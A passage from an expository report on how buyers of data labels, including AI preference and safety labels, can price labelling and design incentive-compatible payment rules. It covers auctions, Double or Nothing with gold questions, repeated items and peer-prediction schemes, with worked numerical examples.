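A buyer can avoid asking about costs by posting a price, which labellers do best to accept if it covers their cost. But each decision reveals only whether that person's cost is above or below the price. In the example with three labellers, a posted price of $0.14 hires the two cheapest for $0.28 a pair, well below the auction's $0.40, but the buyer would need luck or experience to choose that price. At $0.12 only one labeller accepts, while at $0.25 all three do, and a buyer who takes the first two to arrive may miss the cheapest.

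Buyers can gain that experience by adjusting the price as they go. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) sets prices for people who cannot fabricate data but may lie about what it costs them to provide it. The buyer uses past data to price new data. The bound on prediction error is on the order of 1/√*B* for a budget of *B*, so halving the bound takes four times the budget. *Active Incentive Learning* chooses the payment that produces the best model for a given budget when labellers' performance varies. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) learns what price will get workers to put in effort while asking them only for their answers.

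The loss from posting prices may be modest. *Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* (2015) shows that posted prices come reasonably close to the best sealed-bid auction when each extra worker adds less value than the one before. If the budget has to hold only on average, posted prices achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. But the model assumes that the buyer already knows how costs are distributed. Labellers who keep coming back can also have a reason to respond untruthfully to adaptive prices, because refusing a low price today may persuade the buyer to offer a higher one tomorrow.

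### Why platforms post prices, and what auctions would do to pay

*Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* notes that sealed-bid auctions are rare on platforms like Mechanical Turk. One likely reason is that a conventional auction would keep early arrivals waiting for others to bid. In *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Singer and Mittal instead design pricing rules for workers who arrive one by one. Bidding also requires newcomers to price a task they have never tried. Buyers with wage-setting power have another reason to avoid auctions, because they can post a low price and still get most of the workers they need.

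A buyer can test labellers' skill rather than rely on their own claims about it, but labellers bear much of the cost of testing when the tests are unpaid. A buyer can also learn about skill from the work itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues treat choosing a labeller like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The buyer tries everyone and gradually shifts work to those whose labels have the least noise. This also avoids relying on self-reports, but the buyer pays for poor labels while learning.

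The models suggest that an auction's effect on pay would depend mainly on how many people bid. Suppose again that costs are spread evenly between $0.05 and $0.25 an item and the buyer needs two labellers:

| Labellers bidding | Average price per item | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $6.27 |
| 30 | $0.07 | $4.16 |
| 100 | $0.06 | $3.36 |

With three bidders, the winners earn substantial rents, probably more than a well-informed buyer would offer as a posted price. With 100, almost all the rent disappears and pay approaches the lowest floor in the pool, $3 an hour. On a global platform, the winners would often be the people with the worst outside options. For specialists, who have few rivals, an auction could well pay more than a posted price. But the auctions by Garg and colleagues and Hu and colleagues award the whole contract to a single winner,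 so the other bidders would earn nothing for the time they spent preparing bids.

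## Paying by checks: known answers, expert review and repeated items

Bonuses, pass marks and threats of removal work only if the buyer can judge at least some of the labels. The buyer can mix in items with known answers (gold questions), ask an expert to review a sample, or show labellers the same item twice to see whether their answers match. The choice of check matters for incentive compatibility (IC) because labellers have a reason to be careful only in ways the check can detect.

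### Double or Nothing

A labeller who has to answer every item will guess at the hard ones, and the buyer can't tell these guesses from confident answers. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) lets labellers skip items, and its payment rule makes answering worthwhile only when they are confident enough.

The buyer chooses a confidence threshold *T* and hides *G* gold questions at random positions in the task. The labeller's bonus starts low. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/*T*, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer wipes it out, leaving only the minimum payment. A labeller who gets *C* gold questions right and none wrong earns:

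$$\text{pay} = \mu_{\min} + (\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min})\,T^{\,G-C}$$

Here *μ*ₘᵢₙ and *μ*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest possible payments. Suppose the labeller thinks their best answer to a gold question has a probability *p* of being right. Answering multiplies the expected bonus by *p*/*T* and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering raises it only if *p* is greater than *T*. Labellers don't know which items are gold, and their answers to the other items don't affect their pay, so they do best to apply this threshold to every item.

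With three gold questions, a threshold of 50%, a minimum of zero and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Suppose each question has four options, and a labeller is 90% sure of the first gold question, 70% sure of the second and 40% sure of the third. Answering only the first two earns 25.2 cents on average, compared with 20.2 cents for answering all three and 18 cents for answering only the first.

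(A 50% threshold would be useless for two-choice questions, since the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they set the threshold at two-thirds.)

A simpler rule gives labellers the same reason to skip. It adds up separate payments for each gold question, in this case 26.7 cents for a right answer, 13.3 cents for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The difference is in how much each rule pays people who contribute little:

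| Labeller | Expected pay, Double or Nothing | Expected pay, additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is 90% sure of every answer and answers everything | 58.3 cents | 72 cents |
| Skips everything | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Picks one of the four options at random every time | 1.25 cents | 20 cents |

Adding gold questions lowers a random guesser's expected pay under Double or Nothing but doesn't change it under the additive rule. Shah and Zhou prove that no rule with the same incentives and maximum payment pays a random guesser less than Double or Nothing does.

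### Why only one rule qualifies

Shah and Zhou narrow down the possible rules by adding a condition they call "no free lunch". If a labeller answers at least one gold question and gets all the ones they answer wrong, they must receive only the minimum payment. The additive rule violates this condition, because a labeller with one wrong answer and two skips still gets 26.7 cents.

The condition looks mild, since it seems to leave room for a rule that forgives one mistake out of three. But Shah and Zhou prove that Double or Nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies it. The proof starts from a labeller whose confidence in an answer is exactly *T*, who must be indifferent between answering and skipping. If *f* is the bonus, then for any one gold question:

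$$T \times f(\text{right}) + (1-T) \times f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

This must hold for every combination of results on the other gold questions, because the labeller could have any level of confidence in those answers.

Under the no-free-lunch condition, a labeller who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest receives no bonus. If the labeller answers one of the skipped questions instead, the equation requires a weighted average of the bonuses for a right and a wrong answer to be zero. Neither bonus can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step for the other skipped questions shows that one wrong answer always reduces the bonus to zero, however many others are right.

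When *f*(wrong) is zero, the equation becomes *f*(right) = *f*(skip)/*T*, so each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*. The maximum payment then determines the starting amount.

A buyer might also want to pay no bonus to a labeller who skips every question. Shah and Zhou show that this would remove the incentive to skip, because a labeller who is unsure of every answer would lose nothing by guessing.

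### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. They used nine tasks, including naming the breeds of dogs in 85 photographs, matching 126 flags to continents and transcribing ten audio clips. For each task, one group of 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each gold question they got right. Another 35 could skip questions and were paid by Double or Nothing, and a third group of 35 also reported how sure they were. That made 945 completed tasks.

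Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and in most tasks the total cost was similar or lower. Because they also gave fewer answers, Shah and Zhou compared majority votes among three to eleven workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the votes contained fewer errors when workers could skip, often less than half as many.

The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the payment rule, because the groups differed in both the rule and the option to skip. A group that could skip under the additive rule would have separated the two effects. In Shah and Zhou's simulations, skipping alone made majority votes more accurate when the simulated workers followed the threshold, so an "I'm not sure" button might have helped even with ordinary pay. The maximum bonus also differed between the groups. For the dog photographs, it was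 about $1 under Double or Nothing and 56 cents for workers who had to answer everything.

Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and did not expect workers to understand the rule fully after a few minutes. They argue that IC matters more in the long run, once people have had time to look for ways to game a rule, a claim that experiments this short cannot test.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) object in *Millionaire* that skipping can leave the buyer with too few labels when many items are hard. They let an unsure labeller ask for a hint before answering, and their payment rule penalises using hints. This keeps the number of labels up, but someone has to write the hints. The method also suits only questions with a right answer, since a hint about which chatbot response is better would push labellers towards the buyer's opinion.

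### What one honest mistake costs

Under Double or Nothing, even careful people can often lose their whole bonus. The dog task has seven gold questions, so someone who answers everything and has a 90% chance of getting each question right would lose the whole bonus 52% of the time.

Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents, so workers who do tens or hundreds a day soon earn close to the average. This holds for tasks of that size. In the 80-cent example, a labeller who is 90% sure of every answer would earn about $58 on average from 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of about $3.60. The reply is much weaker for longer tasks, as the report's worked example shows.

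Suppose an hour's batch has 60 two-choice items, including six gold questions, and the threshold is 75%. Careful work costs $9 an hour and makes the labeller 90% sure of each answer. Without any effort, the labeller is only 50% sure and so does best to skip everything. To make careful work just as attractive as skipping, the buyer has to set the maximum bonus at:

$$\frac{9}{0.9^6 - 0.75^6} \approx \$25.46$$

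A careful labeller then expects $13.53 an hour, not far above the $12 floor and well below the $20.25 that separate bonuses would cost. The rule also removes the incentive to guess on a few items, which pass marks create. Because the bonus multiplies, each item done carefully raises the value of care on the next, so labellers do best to work carefully on all the items or none.

But in 47% of hours, a careful labeller would get nothing. Over a 29-hour week they would earn about $392, give or take $68, compared with a spread of $22 under the earlier rule that checked one item an hour. Individual rationality (IR) holds on average but often fails after the fact. Someone who skips every item is guaranteed $4.53 an hour, which is more than the $3 outside option. At this bonus, a labeller who dislikes risk would therefore rather skip everything than work carefully.

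Risk aversion also distorts the decision to skip a single item. Suppose money is worth its square root to a labeller, so that four times the pay is only twice as good. If a right answer doubles the bonus, this labeller will skip any item they are less than 71% sure of, rather than 50%. Shah and Zhou show how to adjust the rule for a known attitude to risk. Here, each right answer would have to quadruple the bonus, making the payments even more uneven. The buyer would also need to know each labeller's attitude to risk.

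A gold question with the wrong answer in the buyer's key does even more damage, because everyone who answers it correctly loses their entire bonus.

### Ways to soften the penalty

In another version of the rule, labellers can choose between two levels of confidence. In the bridge task, a right answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50%, and a wrong one reduced it to zero. A right answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40%, and a wrong one halved it. With these numbers, labellers do best to skip a question if they are less than about 56% confident, choose "moderately sure" if they are between 56% and about 83% confident, and choose "absolutely sure" above that.

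This lets nervous labellers give up a little expected pay to avoid any risk of losing the whole bonus. Someone who is 90% sure of all three gold questions expects 14.5 cents by marking them "absolutely sure" and 13.3 cents by marking them "moderately sure", the safer option. But labellers who choose the safer option for this reason mislead the buyer about their confidence.

Approval voting lets a labeller tick every answer that might be right, which is useful when they can rule out some answers but not settle on one. Each extra tick reduces the bonus by a fixed share, and the labeller gets no bonus if the right answer isn't ticked. Suppose each extra tick costs 25% of the bonus, and a labeller is sure that a dog is one of two breeds. Ticking both pays 75% of the full bonus. Ticking only the likelier breed pays the full bonus if that breed is right and nothing otherwise, so it pays more on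 average only if the labeller is more than 75% sure of that breed.

A labeller who ticks two breeds gives the buyer a less precise label than one who ticks a single breed, but the buyer can learn more from it than from a skip. For example, if one person ticks two terrier breeds and another ticks one of those terriers and a spaniel, only one breed fits both answers.

Neither version fully removes the risk of losing everything through one mistake. A buyer who wants to forgive occasional mistakes can use the additive rule, but will then pay more to people who guess or skip.

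### Expert review of preference labels

All these rules need questions with a right answer, and preference questions often don't have one. Two careful people can disagree about which chatbot response is better, so a buyer who finds a disagreement can't tell whether the labeller was careless or has different taste.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much this weakens expert review. In their model, *η* is again the share of comparisons that a labeller considers properly instead of guessing. If a share *p* of careful labellers would prefer the first response, and the expert would choose it with probability *p*ₑ, then the labeller and the expert agree with probability:

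$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both probabilities are 95%, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin. If both are 60%, the careful labeller agrees only 52% of the time, so the payer can learn almost nothing about effort from the expert's opinion.

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels a buyer would have to review to tell a fully careful labeller from one who guesses on some of the items. For three of four preference datasets, the buyer would need 100 to 500 labels per labeller to get reasonably low error rates. For the fourth, Skywork, the buyer would need far fewer because most of the comparisons had a clear winner.

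These figures are best cases because they come from a lower bound on the error of any test, including one that knows exactly how divided people are over each comparison. A real expert would probably need more. The figures are also rough, because the researchers inferred how divided people would be from ratings and model predictions rather than by polling people.

For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly review could therefore mean rechecking hundreds of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

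### Showing the same item twice

Their alternative is to show labellers some comparisons twice and count how often they choose the same response. This compares people with themselves, so differences in taste don't matter. In the model, careless answers match half the time, and careful ones match with probability 1 − *δ*/2, where *δ* allows for people who change their minds. The overall chance of a match is:

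$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If *δ* is 0.02, a fully careful labeller gives matching answers 99% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items gives them 89% of the time. With 50 repeated items, a buyer who allows up to two mismatches would fail about 1% of fully careful labellers and pass about 8% of those who guess on a fifth of the items. The repeats cost the buyer only the labeller's usual pay for 50 more items.

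Liu, Wang and colleagues found that repeated items beat even the best-case expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements where most preferences were close to evenly split. More informative checks bring the buyer's profit closer to what it would be if the buyer could see labellers' effort.

But the result depends on careless labellers answering at random. A labeller who always picks the first response matches their earlier answers every time without reading anything, while a careful labeller matches 99% of the time. If pay depends on matches, the careless labeller earns more. A larger bonus widens the gap, so no payment based on matches can make careful work the better choice.

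The proposed test doesn't guard against this, because it counts only matches. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that carelessness with a "fixed pattern" is easier to detect, but they are referring to expert review. With repeated items, a fixed pattern hides carelessness because it produces matching answers.

The buyer can fix this problem by swapping the order of the two responses the second time. Someone who always picks the first response will then contradict themselves on every repeat. But someone who always picks the longer response will still match every time while barely looking at the text. A labeller who recognises a repeated prompt can also remember or look up their earlier guess and give it again. To catch people who favour length, the buyer needs gold questions where the longer response is clearly worse.

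### Finding gold questions among preference labels

Some comparisons do have a clear winner, and Liu and colleagues propose a way to find them in their paper on golden questions. Good gold questions need near-certain answers and should look like the other items, so that labellers treat them the same way. A reward model, trained on preference labels, can estimate the probability that people would prefer the first response in a comparison. The buyer uses the items whose probability is furthest from 50%, ideally after an expert has reviewed them.

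Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of items it was most confident about. One of the six, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4 rather than people, so any agreement there is only between two AI systems. The method could also build the reward model's biases into the test. If the model is confident partly because one response is longer, a labeller who favours length will pass. The clearest items are also the easiest, so they will catch people who click at random more reliably than people who read a little too fast.

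They then recruited 90 labellers on Prolific, who each chose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of these were checks, and everyone received the same base pay plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both right. For 45 labellers, the checks were gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an explicit attention check added, which told them which response to select. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers and served as a measure of quality:

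| Type of check | Accuracy of labellers who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good labellers, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Each labeller's accuracy is based on only seven answers, so one mistake lowers it by 14 percentage points. If accuracy typically varied that much between labellers, the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of at least 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

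The two types of check also tested different things. One of the explicit checks told labellers to select a response that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media. A conscientious person who went straight to the two responses and chose the safer one would have failed it.

The study can't show how pay affects quality, because base pay and bonus were the same for everyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that gold questions "may better influence careful behavior", but the gaps could just as well arise because careful people are more likely to pass, whatever they are paid. Measuring the bonus's effect would have required a comparison group with the same gold questions and either no bonus or a different bonus.

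### When labellers recognise the checks

Gold questions work only if labellers can't pick them out. Those who do many tasks may notice that the same items keep coming back, or that some are unusually easy, and they can share what they find. Liu and colleagues warn that using too few gold questions leaves the system open to this, and suggest a few tens or up to a hundred. (Sentinel items, which test whether labellers check AI suggestions, are the subject of a later section.)

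A labeller who recognises the gold questions needs to be careful only on those. In the worked example, six of the 60 items in an hour are gold, and each gold item answered correctly earns $4. Someone who works carefully throughout nets $12.60 an hour. Someone who recognises all six and guesses on the rest earns the same bonuses for only $0.90 worth of effort, so they net $20.70. They score 90% on the checks but get only about 32 of the 60 items right.

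Labellers don't have to recognise every gold question for this to happen. Each one they spot makes it less likely that any of the remaining items is a check, so care on those items is worth less:

| Share of gold questions the labeller recognises | Lowest bonus that makes care on the other items worthwhile | Expected hourly pay for a careful labeller |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.75 | $20.25 |
| Half | $7.13 | $38.48 |
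| Nine in ten | $34.13 | $184.28 |
| All | No bonus is enough | – |

At $4, a labeller who recognises at least 7% of gold questions does better by guessing on the other items. A buyer can slow this recognition by replacing gold questions often and drawing them from the same data as the ordinary items, but new gold questions cost money to find and verify.

Expert review avoids the problem because the buyer can choose which items to review after the labeller has submitted them. For close preferences, however, it needs hundreds of reviews per labeller.

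## Paying by comparison with other labellers

Gold questions stop working once labellers recognise them, and many preference labels have no right answer to check against. A buyer can instead compare labellers with each other, an approach that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They had in mind product reviews and journal refereeing, where a rater's opinion is private and no objective result will confirm it.

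Because each labeller's pay depends on other people's answers, incentive compatibility (IC) can't hold in dominant strategies. Honest work can at most be an equilibrium.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a labeller whenever their answer matches a peer's. Suppose labellers sort chatbot responses into harmless and harmful. 95% of the responses are harmless, and a labeller who reads one carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time. Two honest labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

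$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Someone who always answers "harmless" without reading agrees with an honest peer whenever that peer says "harmless":

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

So the labeller who reads nothing earns more and saves the effort. A larger payment for each match only widens the gap.

Labellers who have read the response also have a reason to misreport their judgement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and an honest labeller calls 40 of those harmful, along with 190 of the other 950. A second honest labeller would call only 70 of those 230 harmful. A labeller who thinks a response is harmful therefore has a 70% chance of matching an honest peer by calling it harmless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such rules, gives the example of a labeller who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph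 but does better to write "lynx", because few peers will know the species.

### Scoring the prediction behind an answer

Miller and colleagues treat each answer as a prediction about what a peer will say. The buyer uses the labeller's answer to work out how likely each peer answer is, then applies a proper scoring rule to those probabilities. In the example, an answer of "harmful" implies a 30% chance that the peer says "harmful", and an answer of "harmless" implies a 21% chance. Under the quadratic rule, a labeller who thinks a response is harmful expects a score of 0.788 for saying so and 0.779 for calling it harmless. Labellers don't need to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust the buyer to do it correctly.

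The buyer can multiply every score by the same amount to make effort worthwhile, and add a constant so that individual rationality (IR) holds ex ante, interim or ex post. But reading the responses raises the expected score by only about 0.002 over always answering "harmless", so if reading costs $0.15 an item in effort, as in the worked example, a full score has to pay about $70. The buyer also has to know how common harmful responses are and how accurate the labellers are, and the labellers have to share those beliefs.

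### Correlated agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) proposed a rule for two-choice tasks that needs much less knowledge. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the rule to tasks with more than two possible answers and called it correlated agreement. In its simplest form, a labeller gains a point if their answer matches a peer's answer to the same item, and loses a point if it matches the peer's answer to a different item. Matches on different items can't come from having read the same response, so they measure how often two labellers would agree by chance.

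Honest labellers say "harmless" 77% of the time, so their answers to different items match with probability:

$$0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.6458$$

Two honest labellers match 68% of the time on the same item and 64.58% of the time on different items, so their expected score is 0.68 − 0.6458, or about 0.034. Someone who always says "harmless" matches an honest peer 77% of the time in both cases, so their expected score is zero. If everyone always says "harmless", both match rates are 100% and the score is again zero.

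The rule also removes the reason to hide a harmful response. A labeller who sees a harmful response and reports it matches the peer 30% of the time on that item and 23% of the time on another, for a gain of 0.07. If the labeller calls it harmless instead, the match rates are 70% and 77%, for a loss of 0.07.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for all labellers to work carefully and honestly, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected reward. This holds even if labellers differ in accuracy, randomise their answers or behave differently on different items. The proof requires that labellers are more than 50% accurate and cannot tell which items their peers are likely to be weak on.

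### What a thin margin costs

If labellers are right with probability *a* and a share *h* of items is harmless, the honest score is:

$$2(2a-1)^2\,h(1-h)$$

It shrinks towards zero as one answer comes to dominate, so the buyer has to make each point worth more:

| Share of items that are harmless | Expected score for honest work | Value of a point that covers $0.15 of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.180 | $0.83 |
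| 80% | 0.115 | $1.30 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $4.39 |
| 99% | 0.007 | $21.04 |

At $4.39 a point, a careful labeller expects to earn $0.15 an item. That covers the effort but not the $0.05 outside option, so IR requires a base of at least $0.05 an item, or $3 an hour. With that minimum base, expected pay is $12 an hour, exactly the floor, and the buyer seems to pay no rent.

Individual scores are mostly noise. A careful labeller gains a point on 19% of items, loses one on 16% and scores zero on the rest. Pay for an hour of 60 items averages $12 with a standard deviation of about $20, so the labeller would owe the buyer money in almost three hours out of ten.

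Limited liability rules this out. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that adding 1 to every score keeps all payments at zero or above. In the example, this adds a base of $4.39 an item, so careful work costs the buyer $272 an hour, and someone who always answers "harmless" without doing the work would collect $263 an hour. A buyer who settles accounts once an hour could use a base of about $40 an hour, which would cover the losses in at least 99 hours out of 100, but careful work would still cost about $49 an hour.

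Comparing each answer with several peers' answers and paying the average score reduces the noise, as Miller and colleagues suggest for their own rule, but it can't remove the noise from the labeller's own honest mistakes. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes treat variable scores as a matter of fairness as well as risk. They measured this variability by simulating several rules on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX.

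### Two truth serums

The peer truth serum avoids fines by paying only for matches, and it pays more when the matching answer is rare. If a share *R* of answers is "harmful", a match on "harmful" earns 1/*R* points. The buyer has to know these shares in advance.

In the example, a match on "harmless" is worth 1/0.77 points and a match on "harmful" is worth 1/0.23. An honest labeller expects 1.097 points per item, and a labeller who always gives the same answer expects exactly 1. For the difference to cover $0.15 of effort, a point has to be worth $1.55, so a match on "harmless" pays $2.02 and a match on "harmful" pays $6.75.

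The next table compares the cost of paying by comparison with the cost of using gold questions for the same labellers. It assumes that "harmful" is the correct answer to half the gold questions, so a labeller who always answers "harmless" gets only half of them right.

| Payment rule, with no negative payments | Expected hourly pay for careful work | Expected hourly pay for always answering "harmless" |
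|---|---|---|
| Bonus for right answers to gold questions | $24 | $15 |
| Peer truth serum | $102 | $93 |
| Correlated agreement with 1 added to each score | $272 | $263 |

The gap is $9 in every row, but a buyer without gold questions pays four to eleven times as much to create it.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the buyer to know how common each answer is. Labellers give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If labellers expect 15% of people to say "harmful" and 20% do, "harmful" scores well. The reasoning is that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so each labeller should expect their own view to be underestimated. Labellers also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

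The method requires labellers to answer a second question about every item, and the original version also needs a large crowd for each item. Later versions work with as few as two or three people. Labellers must also start from the same beliefs, but Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start from very different ones.

### Equilibria in which nobody reads anything

Every labeller could do well by ignoring the items, provided the others do the same. Suppose the buyer in the example has fixed the peer truth serum's payments in advance and all the labellers agree to answer "harmful" every time. Each then earns $6.75 an item, or $405 an hour, compared with $102 an hour for honest work. If the buyer instead calculated the shares from the submitted answers, a unanimous answer would earn only $1.55 an item. Careful labellers keep exactly the same amount after subtracting their effort,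 so they would have no reason to prefer honesty.

A conspiracy can involve only some of the labellers. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies groups of limited size that deviate together, and gives an example of 40 people out of 100. If 40 out of 100 labellers always said "harmful" under the fixed payments above, each would earn about $3.60 an item without reading anything.

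Correlated agreement does better, since constant answers earn nothing. But if everyone reverses their labels, they earn as much as if everyone were honest. Labellers can also coordinate on something easier to observe than harm. Suppose 10% of responses contain a swear word and everyone labels exactly those responses harmful. Their labels match on every shared item and on 82% of pairs of different items, so they score 0.18, more than five times the honest score. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* acknowledges this limitation. Labellers don't need to communicate to coordinate this way, because many shortcuts are obvious enough to find independently.

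Buyers can respond by matching labellers at random and keeping their identities secret, or by redesigning the payments. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) analyses all the equilibria of the original method, including those in which people randomise or behave differently from each other, to find ways of making honesty stand out. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance that a labeller's peer is a trusted person who reports honestly, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their rule.

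That result depends on the buyer scaling up the pay. If one peer in twenty is trusted and all the others always say "harmless", honest work earns a twentieth of its usual score. The buyer would then have to pay about $88 per point instead of $4.39 to persuade the first labeller to start reading.

### Labellers who care about more than their average score

All these rules make honesty best on average, which is enough only if labellers value every extra point equally. Labellers who dislike risk, or who get a bonus for scoring above a cut-off, don't. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. For any score, honest labelling must give at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other behaviour. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers higher scores.

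The peer truth serum fails this test. Its largest payment in the example, $6.75, goes to labellers who match on "harmful". An honest labeller receives it for 7% of items, while one who always says "harmful" receives it for 23%. Zhang and colleagues show that correlated agreement can fail too, and that output agreement passes only if, for every answer a labeller might reach, a peer is most likely to have reached the same one. Output agreement therefore fails when 95% of items are harmless.

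In principle, the buyer can solve the problem with a lottery that turns each labeller's score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. Labellers can then improve their chance of winning only by raising their expected score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk. In the example, an hour of honest work under correlated agreement would give a labeller a 51.7% chance of winning, compared with 50% for always answering "harmless". The prize would have to be about $526 for that difference to be worth $9 of effort.

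Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by splitting the items into groups and running a separate lottery for each. For two-choice tasks, they also propose enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how often each answer should appear, and if a labeller uses one too often, the buyer switches some of those answers at random before counting matches. If 14 of 60 answers must be "harmful", someone who always says "harmless" gets 14 random "harmful" labels and matches an honest peer about 64% of the time, compared with almost 68% for an honest labeller. In most of their tests with two possible answers, this rule responded to effort more reliably than the others that meet the stronger standard. With three or more possible answers, it guarantees only that honesty is best on average.

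### When labellers see more than they can report

Most of the theory assumes that a labeller sees a response as either "harmful" or "harmless" and then reports it. Real responses vary in how harmful they are, so the labeller has to decide where to draw the line. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that the payment rule can change that decision.

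In one example, each labeller's impression of an item is a number made up of a shared part and a personal part, both averaging zero. The buyer asks for "high" if the impression is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise, and pays labellers for agreeing with a peer. A labeller whose impression is 0.11 should say "high", but there is only a 48% chance that a peer's impression is also above 0.1, so "low" pays better. Once labellers just above 0.1 switch to "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and those just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. The threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low" about every item.

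Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule resists this collapse, but in many cases the line between labels settles at a single point that depends on how impressions vary, not on what the buyer asked for. This matters for safety labels, where a written guideline is supposed to define what counts as harmful. A buyer could pay labellers correctly for honest work and still get labels that don't follow the guideline.

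Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer answers, such as low, medium and high, paying by correlated agreement and then converting the answers into the two categories the buyer wants. This gives the buyer more stable dividing lines between the categories to choose from, but still not a completely free choice. Miller and colleagues had an earlier solution for coarse answers, but they proved it only for two underlying types of item and left more complex cases open. Their solution also requires the buyer to know how labellers' impressions of each type are distributed.

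### Honest minority views

Peer prediction has its greatest appeal for preference labels, but it can also penalise people for sincerely disagreeing with the majority.

Suppose each comparison pairs a short response with a long one in random order, and 80% of labellers always prefer the short one while the other 20% always prefer the long one. A majority labeller matches a random peer 80% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, for an average score of 0.3. An honest minority labeller matches only 20% of the time on the same item and scores −0.3 on average. At 50 cents a point, which just covers the majority's effort, the majority earn $9 an hour and the honest minority lose $9 an hour on top of their effort. Minority labellers can avoid this loss by choosing the short response or by quitting. In both cases, almost everyone will appear to prefer short responses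 in the data.

The peer truth serum doesn't help, because "first" and "second" are equally common answers. The Bayesian truth serum can help, since a minority view scores well if it is more common than people predicted. But the view loses this advantage if everyone already knows how common it is.

Miller and colleagues propose modelling each labeller's tastes. If the buyer knows from past ratings that one person likes action films and another likes romantic comedies, it can calculate what each one's opinion implies about the other's. A labeller with unusual tastes then loses nothing by reporting honestly. This requires a long record of honest ratings from each labeller. If some have imitated the majority from the start, the buyer will wrongly infer that they share its tastes.

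### Paying by distance from a fitted prediction

A buyer who collects labels to train a model can also use a model to check them. Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a rule of this kind in 2015 for numerical labels, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10. The buyer fits a model to everyone else's labels, uses it to predict this labeller's answer and pays:

$$\text{pay} = b - d\,(y - \hat{f}(x))^2$$

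Here *y* is the labeller's rating of item *x*, *f̂*(*x*) is the prediction, *b* is a base payment, and *d* is the deduction per squared point of distance. If labellers report what they see, the expected squared distance is the variance of the labeller's own error plus the variance of the prediction's error. The labeller can reduce only the first variance, so taking more care raises their expected pay by the same amount however careless the others are.

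Suppose careful ratings and the predictions both have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the average squared distance between them is 2. True severity varies between items with a standard deviation of 2, so someone who reports the average every time has an average squared distance of 5 from the predictions. A deduction of $0.05 per squared point then makes careful work pay $0.15 more per item, which covers the effort. With a base of $0.30, a careful labeller expects $0.20 an item, or $12 an hour, with a standard deviation of about $1.10. The payment for a single item can be negative, but the total for an hour of careful work almost never would be.

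This is much cheaper than correlated agreement in the earlier example because severity ratings are more informative than a yes-or-no label that is nearly always "harmless", and because a good fitted prediction is less noisy than a single peer's report. The invented numbers favour this method, though. If severity hardly varied, reporting the average would be almost as good as careful work. And if everyone reported the same number, the model would learn to predict that number.

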